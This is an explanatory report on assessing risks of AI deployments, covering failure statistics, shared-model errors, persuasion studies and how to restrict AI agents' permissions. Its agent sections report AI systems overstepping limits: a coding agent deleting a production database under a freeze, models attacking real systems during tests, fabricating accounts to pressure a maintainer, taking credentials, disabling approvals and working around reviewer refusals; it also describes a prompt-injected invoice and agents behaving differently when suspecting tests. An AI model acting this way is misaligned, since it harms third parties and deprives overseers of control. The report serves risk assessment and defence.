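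Jackson and colleagues describe another method, by Wisakanto and colleagues, that may suit such open-ended systems better. The assessor goes through a system's capabilities, knowledge, affordances and areas of impact, rather than starting from a list of known failures, and considers harm from both competence and incompetence. For example, the companion could cause harm by being too persuasive or by failing to recognise a crisis.

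### One model, three records

An assessor can now fill in a short record for each deployment. The details below are invented.

| | Drafting tool | Companion chatbot | Pump agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Drafting routine letters and reports | Conversation and emotional support | Keeping water pressure steady at low cost |
| Users | 200 trained staff | 50 million people a week, including some who are ill or very lonely | Six control-room operators |
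| Other people affected | Those who receive the letters | Users' families and friends | 80,000 people who drink the water |
| Affordances | One shared folder | Memory of past chats, phone notifications | Sensor readings, pump controller |
| Permissions | Read files and write drafts, but not send them | Message the user at any time | Change pump speeds without approval, within fixed limits |
| Human check | An employee reads every draft | None before the user sees a message | An operator can reverse a change afterwards |
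| Operating domain | Routine business in English | Almost any subject | Flow within a set range, working sensors, operator on duty |
| Possible losses | A false statement, a leak of personal details | Harmful advice, dependence, a missed crisis | Illness, burst pipes, no water |
| Example of an unsafe action | Putting one customer's details in another's letter | Continuing a role-play when the user needs urgent help | Slowing a pump during peak demand |
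| Main unknown | Whether staff will keep reading drafts carefully | How many users are vulnerable | What the agent does when a sensor is wrong |

The drafting tool and the companion would look similar if the assessor recorded only what they can do. Both produce text, and neither controls equipment. They differ mainly in how many people use them, who those people are, and whether someone checks the text before it can do harm.

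The pump agent can change physical equipment before anyone has looked at its decision. A record that focused on reach would still make it seem the safest of the three, because it has the fewest users and the clearest operating domain. Most of the people a mistake would harm have never used the agent and may not know it exists, so the record needs a separate entry for them.

The entries inform different parts of the expected-harm calculation. The number of users affects the number of uses, while the operating domain and the human check affect how often a mistake leads to harm. The losses and the people affected help show how bad that harm would be. The record doesn't contain the estimates themselves. If the assessor doesn't know something, it is better to write that down than to guess.

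The unknowns also show what to investigate next. The company could plant errors in some drafts and see whether staff catch them. The app's owner could survey its users, and the utility could feed the agent false sensor readings in a simulation.

### Deployments that nobody has listed

The water utility can fill in its record because it knows its own pumps, but the model's developer cannot list every deployment of a general-purpose model. It may have thousands of customers, some of whom have not yet decided what to build. The EU Code allows for this by saying that companies should consider the software around a model only "as reasonably foreseeable", according to the copy of its text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

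Engineers have had trouble analysing products without knowing how they will be used, even products with far fewer possible uses than a language model. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, allows a supplier to analyse a part without knowing how a particular vehicle will use it. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult for an electric motor because the analyst had to consider every possible arrangement, such as one motor for each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle.

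A developer can simplify the problem by assessing classes of deployment. One class might be deployments in which a trained employee checks the model's text before anyone relies on it. The developer could assess a demanding example and publish the conditions that other deployments in the class must meet. This works only if the classes reflect the facts that change the risk. A class for all systems that only produce text would include both the drafting tool and the companion, so the definition also needs to cover who the users are and how many there are.

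The developer can also prohibit uses that nobody has assessed. The European Commission's Code mentions licences and usage restrictions among the ways to limit a model with unacceptable risks. For example, a developer could forbid customers to connect its model to physical equipment until they have supplied a record and someone has reviewed it. Banning every unassessed use would go too far, because it would stop a teacher from writing a quiz in a way the developer had not thought of. Any ban is also hard to enforce, especially once the developer has published the weights.

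Alternatively, the developer could write down its assumptions, and each deployer could check them against its own plans. The Code already requires the developer to record its assumptions, but in a report for the EU's AI Office. A water utility deciding whether to use the model may never see the full version.

Combining these approaches seems more realistic than relying on just one. Many deployments probably fall into a few low-risk classes that a developer could approve in advance. The developer could then prohibit only uses such as the control of infrastructure, where a mistake could do serious damage before anyone notices. The main weakness is that a deployment can move between classes without anyone having to tell the developer. If the company's staff stop reading drafts before sending them, the record becomes inaccurate even though the model and software haven't changed.

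## Estimating what large-scale use adds

A deployment record lists how many people use a system, but an assessor still has to estimate how that number affects the risk. The simplest assumption is that twice as many uses cause twice as much harm. This works for common, unrelated mistakes, because testers can measure how often they happen. It works less well when failures are too rare to show up in tests, when many organisations fail at the same moment, or when a system nudges millions of people in the same direction.

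### Rare failures and clean tests

Suppose that a system has a probability *p* of failing harmfully each time someone uses it, and that one use doesn't affect the next. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *N* uses all go well is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. It follows that

chance of at least one failure in N uses = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

At a failure rate of one in a million, 200 staff making 20,000 requests a week with the office drafting tool would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one failure in any given week and a 65% chance over a year. If the companion app has 500 million conversations a week, the same rate would produce about 500 failures every week.

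Testers rarely know *p*. Often they know only that they ran *n* tests and saw no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a simple rule for surgeons in this position, known as the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is above 30, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from finding the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

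(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A developer that sees no failures in 10,000 test conversations therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, there would be about 6 failures in the office's 20,000 weekly requests and about 150,000 in the companion's 500 million weekly conversations. The true numbers may be far lower, or zero. To show with the same confidence that the companion fails no more than once a week, the developer would need 1.5 billion test conversations without a failure.

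The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. But testers often write a few templates and vary the details. If the 10,000 conversations came from 100 templates, and the template alone determined whether the model failed, the developer would effectively have run only 100 tests. The upper limit would then be 3%, or 600 office requests a week.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the number of queries in the same way, and the gaps between models change when gibberish counts as a failure. An assessor should define failure before multiplying.

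A test that asks each question once can make a model look safer than it is, because language model outputs are partly random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

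Ordinary rewording also made a large difference. Another model, Phi-4, had about a 5 in a trillion chance of answering harmfully when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. When it was asked instead about ways to "belittle" someone, the chance was 1.5 in 1,000.

Collecting thousands of answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer to correct for the change. For example, if the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of a failure. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the direct method.

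*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the altered model seldom fails in the ways the original does. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by sampling only from the original model. Their method devotes more of the testing budget to partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

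### Forecasting the worst queries

These methods estimate the risk from a request that testers already have, but in a large deployment much of the danger comes from requests that nobody has tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated this danger with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

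Their method starts with each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if the model behaved well throughout the test. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, *s* = −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

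They then extend the line to find the score that only one query in, say, 100,000 would exceed. If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the riskiest query's probability by the same proportion. In the invented example below, the exponent falls from 6 to 4 within the test, and the forecast reduces it by another third at every step.

| Rarity of the query | Chance of a harmful answer to it | Basis |
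|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) | Measured in a test of 1,000 queries |
| One in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Measured in the same test |
| One in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| One in a million | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful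 answers. The forecasts were also accurate in a smaller test that used sampled answers.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated to deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. The companion app's 500 million conversations are 50,000 times the 10,000 test conversations, so its owner would be extrapolating far beyond the range the researchers checked.

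Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, note that the forecast can fail if the highest scores don't follow a straight line or if the test lacks a rare kind of query that real users send. For example, if one prompt in a hundred million gets past a model's safeguards, a test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including one, while ten billion real prompts would include about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on the rare ones, a better statistical method won't help.

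This was a problem in practice too. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

One proposal is to retrain the model so that its worst failures follow the line. A version of this training that barely changed the model cut the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. However, the retraining experiments used only models with up to 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards. For now, a high forecast is a good reason to delay a large release, but a low one is weak evidence that the release would be safe.

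### When many organisations use the same model

Multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate gives the right average number of failures even if failures come in clusters, but it doesn't show whether they do. For example, 100 lenders might each have a 1% chance every month of a serious fault in their loan system. If their models are unrelated, about one lender fails in an average month, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same month is below one in ten million. If all the lenders use one model, and any fault affects everyone, the average is still one lender a month, but all 100 fail together about once every eight years and none fail in between.

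The shared model is worse for customers because when it fails, they can't go to another lender. In connected services such as utilities, one failure can also cause others.

Researchers call reliance on one algorithm, or on several very similar ones, algorithmic monoculture. Computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

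Averages can also hide who bears the errors. In an example adapted from *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), the same four people apply to two employers, and each employer wrongly rejects two of them. The error rate is 50% whichever applicants are rejected. If the employers reject different people, every applicant is still accepted by one of them, but if they reject the same two, those two have no options left.

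Buying different models helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

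Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. An organisation that bought both so that one would catch the other's errors would have gained almost nothing.

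Several copies of one model provide even less independent judgement. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that *N* copies are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model making forecasts. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

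To see how shared errors might affect people, Kim and colleagues simulated employers that use language models to rank real CVs and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all of them used the same model for the same kind of job, 75% would get none, because every employer would pick the same people. Some of those left out would be unsuitable for the job anyway.

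Monoculture looked better in a second simulation, in which each employer could hire only one person. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the employers used the same model, because the strongest candidates had several offers to choose from. Employers did best with each company's latest model, even though those models shared many errors, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

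Researchers disagree about how much of the agreement between models is monoculture. Two models may fail on the same question just because it is hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same leaderboards and found that allowing for each question's difficulty greatly reduced the excess agreement, and sometimes reversed it. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' answers, so a mistake that all the models share makes a question look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to vanish, and it returned as they added models from other companies.

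The outcome for an applicant whom every employer rejects is the same whether the models are too similar or the CV is hard to assess, but the remedy depends on the cause. Using a wider range of models might fix the similarity problem, while CVs that are hard to assess probably need a person to review them.

### Small effects on many people

Scale can also matter when no individual user suffers a noticeable harm. If a chatbot pushes all its users in the same direction on a policy, the effects add up, and a company could cause this by changing a single instruction. Unrelated errors tend to cancel out, because some push users towards the policy and others push them away from it, so public opinion hardly moves.

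In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well such a push would work. They built a chatbot platform using models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and recruited registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

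The hidden campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that this would change support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The single open conversation changed that support by 21 points.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten people in the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received over twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

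The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to predict how many minds a hidden campaign would change among the companion's 50 million users. Multiplying the two gives 500,000, but the confidence interval runs from 800,000 changes in the wrong direction to 1.85 million in the intended one. The experiment also pushed each person away from their existing view, whereas a company that wanted the policy to pass would push everyone towards it. The study does not show how that would affect people who already agreed.

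How much a real shift mattered would depend on how close the vote was. If 40% of voters used the chatbot and it moved their support by 1 point, the overall result would move by 0.4 points, which could decide only a very close contest. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects in a prominent election. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more chances than usual to influence them. But they only gave the models instructions, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive. The study doesn't show whether the effect lasted beyond the eight weeks.

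A company would also risk losing customers. People in the hidden-campaign group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

A test of persuasive ability alone would have greatly overstated the danger of the hidden campaign. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. But Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was still no evidence that AI persuasion worked outside studies.

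The gap should be smaller for a product whose main purpose is to persuade. A fundraising chatbot tries to persuade people in every conversation, much as the AI systems did in the donation study. An assessor therefore needs to estimate both how often a system will try to persuade people and how well it does so. Other small effects, such as a slight rise in distress, need their own measurements.

### Data, fixes and benefits

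A large deployment also gives its developer more information. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed, and having a new model write the next reply. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and forecast the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. Before release, the method would also have revealed a new problem in which a model used its browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search.

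Few smaller companies have enough conversations to do this with their own data. Outsiders can use public conversation data such as WildChat, which OpenAI found gave less accurate forecasts than its own data but still useful ones. Even OpenAI's method can't reliably measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If each conversation had one message, the companion could fail in the same way up to 2,500 times a week without the simulation detecting it.

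A company with more users also finds a fault sooner, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people harmed. If users report one failure in 100 and the company investigates after five reports, about 500 failures will happen before it investigates, regardless of how many users it has. At a rate of one failure in a million uses, the companion will reach 500 failures in a week and the office tool in about 480 years. If the fix then takes two weeks, the companion will have another 1,000 failures, while the office tool will probably have none. Reports also help only with failures that users notice, and they may not notice bad advice that sounds sensible.

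Benefits also grow with use. The persuasive ability that worries election officials can also correct false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories, depending on their instructions. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting these theories.

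A large number of failures therefore does not by itself show that a deployment does more harm than good. If the companion failed 150,000 times a week and each failure caused $1,000 of harm, the expected harm would be 30 cents per conversation. If the average conversation was worth more than that to users, more conversations like it would add more benefit than harm. This comparison is reasonable if the same people bear the risk and receive the benefit, and if failures are small and separate. It is much less reassuring for the 100 lenders that share one model, because an average cost per loan would not show that they could all fail in the same month.

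## Setting and checking what an AI agent may do

An AI agent can act on its own mistake if it has a tool for doing so and permission to use it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until somebody acts on it.

The consultancy Digitalis recounts a widely cited case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a product runs on. The agent was under a "code and action freeze", an explicit instruction to change nothing more without permission, but it still had the technical means to delete the data. If its login had allowed it only to read the database, its attempt to delete the data would have produced an error message.

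Several things have to go wrong before an agent's mistake does lasting harm:

chance of lasting harm per task = chance the agent attempts a harmful action × chance its access allows the action × chance nobody stops it × chance nobody can undo it

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have gone wrong. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful deletion in one of every 1,000 tasks and its permissions always allow the deletion. If a reviewer misses nine in ten of these attempts and the backup fails in one in ten of the missed cases, the company will lose data in about 9 of every 100,000 tasks. Removing the agent's permission to delete reduces that number to zero, whatever the other figures are, as long as the restriction works.

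### Setting permissions in order

A company that wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices might start by listing what the task needs. The agent has to read the invoices that arrive in one mailbox, compare each one with a purchase order, record it in the accounts and arrange payment. It doesn't need access to the rest of the company's email or the open web. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives similar examples, such as a weather tool that doesn't need to read private emails.

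The next step is to grant the least access that meets those needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the granting of access into five levels, and the table shows how they apply to the invoice agent.

| Level | What the company decides | Limit on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent can see | Mailbox, purchase orders, accounts and payments, but no web browser |
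| Use of a tool | Whether the current step needs it | The payment tool works only after an invoice matches an order |
| Details of the action | Who receives what, and how much | Approved suppliers only, up to the amount on the order |
| Data | How much the tool returns to the agent | Only the last four digits of a bank account |
| Delegation | What a helper agent can do | A helper that reads scanned invoices cannot make payments |

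Many companies will find that their software can't enforce all five. Fine-grained control was still uncommon in practice when *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* appeared in May 2026.

The company then separates reading from writing. The agent can read purchase orders but cannot create or edit them, because otherwise it could make an order match any invoice. Read access can also be risky if the agent can send information out. A fraudulent invoice might contain hidden text instructing the agent to email the supplier list to a stranger, which the agent can't do without permission to send email. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions can combine across several agents. For example, if the invoice agent can message another agent that can send email, the list could still get out, even though neither agent's permissions look dangerous alone.

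Actions that nobody can undo need a person's approval. A wrong entry in the accounts is easy to correct, while money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. The company could let the agent make entries freely but require approval for any payment above $2,000 or to a supplier whose bank details have changed.

Smaller payments would still go out without approval, so the company also sets limits on spending and time. A limit on each payment isn't enough, because an agent stuck in a loop could make 500 payments of $1,999 and lose almost $1 million. With a daily cap on unapproved payments, the most the company can lose this way is

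maximum loss = daily cap × days before someone notices

If the daily cap is $10,000 and somebody checks the accounts every five working days, the company could lose up to $50,000. Checking every day would reduce that to $10,000. The agent's access should also expire when the agent finishes the day's invoices, so that a thief who steals its password later can't use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends tying permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorisation for any increase.

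Finally, the company checks that the boundary exists in practice. A tester can log in with the agent's passwords and digital keys and try everything the agent should be unable to do, such as paying an unknown supplier or reaching an outside website. The tester should repeat this whenever someone changes the system.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in these incidents. Anthropic's first search for them covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included the fourth incident.

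### The UK test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a problem in July 2026 because it had intentionally given agents internet access without limiting what they could do with it.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, such as finding protected data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full ability, it left internet access on and turned off the classifiers that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking.

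In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach a target by tampering with software the target uses. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that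 avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

The agents had internet access so that they could download tools. They didn't need to create accounts or contact strangers, so allowing only downloads from approved sites would probably have been enough. AISI has since decided that its staff must justify internet access each time, and it is building finer network controls and live monitoring.

Other mistakes contributed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules. But agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

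The test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because developers don't offer these models to the public in the configuration that AISI tested. In a similar incident, models that OpenAI was testing compromised parts of the AI platform Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

### Replaying the attack with better information

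Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correct information would have stopped it. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack to state or suggest that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model carry on with simulated tools that could not affect anyone.

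Even after 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample when it resumed the task from a summary, although it could interpret the new facts. When the researchers gave it the same kind of summary and asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have these files too.

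A direct prohibition worked much better than additional facts. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. A user would normally put such a rule in the original instructions, where the model might follow it more reliably.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tested the effect of adding a rule to the user's message. They used ten simulated scenarios that had often led Astra to misbehave in earlier tests. Without the rule, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49.

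A clear rule takes almost no effort to write, so deployers should always include one. But a rule that fails 8% of the time, even in scenarios chosen to be difficult, is not enough to protect other people's computers. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Different models in the same setting

An agent's behavior depends on the model as well as its permissions. In a comparison published in September 2026, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure, outside the assigned task. With cyber safeguards off, the model Sol tried to reach these off-limits targets in 56% of the tests, while the model Astra never did. Both ran in the same simulated setting, so the difference must have come from the models.

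OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that this zero did not prove Astra would respect every boundary. The test had only two planted services, and the tasks were unusually hard. AISI's results support the warning. Souly and colleagues found that, across all their scenarios, Astra tried to deliver malicious code much more often than Sol.

The table compares the two models in several simulated settings. The results for outside software projects come from AISI, and the rest come from OpenAI.

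| Setting | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest hacking tasks | Trying to reach planted off-limits targets | 56% | 0% |
| Hacking tasks with outside software projects | Trying to deliver malicious code to a project | 6% | 29% |
| Office work with an access barrier | Looking for a way round the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Office work with ambiguous instructions | Unauthorised purchases, leaks and other bad outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% |
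| The same office work, with rules on when to ask the user | The same bad outcomes | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra did better in every setting except the one with outside software projects. One possible reason for the exception is that Astra treated the targets there as fake. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran the test with eight models, Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It still broke the rules of its task, but it might have behaved differently with real targets.

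Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

In the office results, telling the agent when to ask for confirmation cut Sol's bad outcomes by more than half, but Sol with these rules still did worse than Astra without them. On this rough comparison, a deployer may gain more from a better model than from another instruction. The deployer should still compare the models in a copy of its own setting, because a ranking from one test may not hold in another.

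### When users approve almost everything

Asking users to confirm an agent's actions helps only if they pay attention. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This could mean that the agent mostly asked to do sensible things, or that users were clicking without reading. The figure covers a single product and doesn't show how much users let the agent do without asking, so it only partly measures the autonomy people grant.

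A company could test the approval step by planting some harmless requests that a careful user should refuse. If users approved 93% of those too, the step would be stopping only 7% of bad requests.

People who see many similar approval prompts may stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. The best remedy is to ask for approval less often. If the invoice agent handles 400 invoices a month and a clerk spends two minutes approving each one, the work takes more than 13 hours a month. If only the 40 invoices that are large or involve new bank details require approval, the work takes 80 minutes, and the clerk can look at each one properly.

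The approval must also come from someone who can refuse. In the ten scenarios Souly and colleagues selected, Astra asked for permission to take specific actions in 82% of runs. No person was there to answer, so the software always replied with the same instruction to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. When an agent runs unattended, the software should therefore block any action that needs approval until a person responds.

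A second model can also review requests, as OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, does for some commands. In a test where the reviewer refused a request, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, and Astra never did. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if both use the same model.

### What tight limits cost

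Tight limits can also stop useful work. OpenAI warns that its safety checks on Astra will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including cyber defense and long-running tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring how often a permission system wrongly blocks actions, how much it delays work and how much it burdens users, as well as how many attacks it prevents.

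A company can compare these costs with the loss it expects the limits to prevent. Suppose the invoice agent's limits wrongly block 20 payments a month, and each one takes 15 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour, for a total of $200 a month. If the limits remove a 1% monthly chance of losing $50,000, they save $500 a month on average and are worth keeping. If the company could get the same protection while blocking only five legitimate payments a month, it should loosen the limits.

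Setting permissions separately for each task could reduce this drawback. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations have traditionally given people access by job role because nobody could reset it for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work. An agent that updates the accounts in the morning and pays invoices in the afternoon would have access to the payment tool only in the afternoon.

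However, a task description can be ambiguous, and an attacker may be able to change it so that the software grants the agent too many permissions. The company still needs to set a maximum set of permissions that no task description can expand.

### Access that nobody meant to grant

Under task-based permissions, an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it becomes, but it may find a different credential.

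OpenAI saw this when it used simulated tools to replay 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks. In one task, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read messages in Slack, a workplace chat app, without asking. In another task, the user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra allowed the helper to take every available action in the connected services and turned off the requirement to approve each one.

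OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%), compared with 73 of Sol's, although Astra had more flags for searching for credentials. OpenAI cautions that its internal work differs from what customers do, so the rate elsewhere could be higher or lower.

Sometimes the deployer has given the agent the excess access by mistake. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that agents are more likely to do this after a temporary failure. An agent with both a read-only database tool and an administrator's tool might therefore switch to the administrator's tool when the read-only one times out.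 If the task doesn't need the administrator's tool, the deployer should remove it.

Agents can also pass access to one another. In AISI's July test, one agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project, explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts, which AISI had never authorised.

A deployer can reduce these risks by removing stored passwords and keys from the agent's machine before the agent starts work. The deployer can also block the agent from creating accounts or changing permissions, including those of its helpers. Regular checks of the accounts and keys in use would reveal any that nobody approved, but would not find an account the agent opened on an outside website.

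## Weighing the consequences of failure in critical infrastructure

Limits on what an AI agent may do reduce the chance that its mistakes cause lasting harm. The worse the harm would be, the smaller that chance needs to be. A company might tolerate one wrong payment a year, but no town would accept a yearly outbreak of illness from its drinking water. Critical infrastructure means services that public safety or the economy depends on, such as power, water and payments. When an AI system will run part of it, an assessor should start with the consequences of a failure and then ask how likely that failure is.

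The OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, suggests to its examiners that a bank may classify an AI system by the possible consequences of a failure, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

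### Office work, advice and direct control

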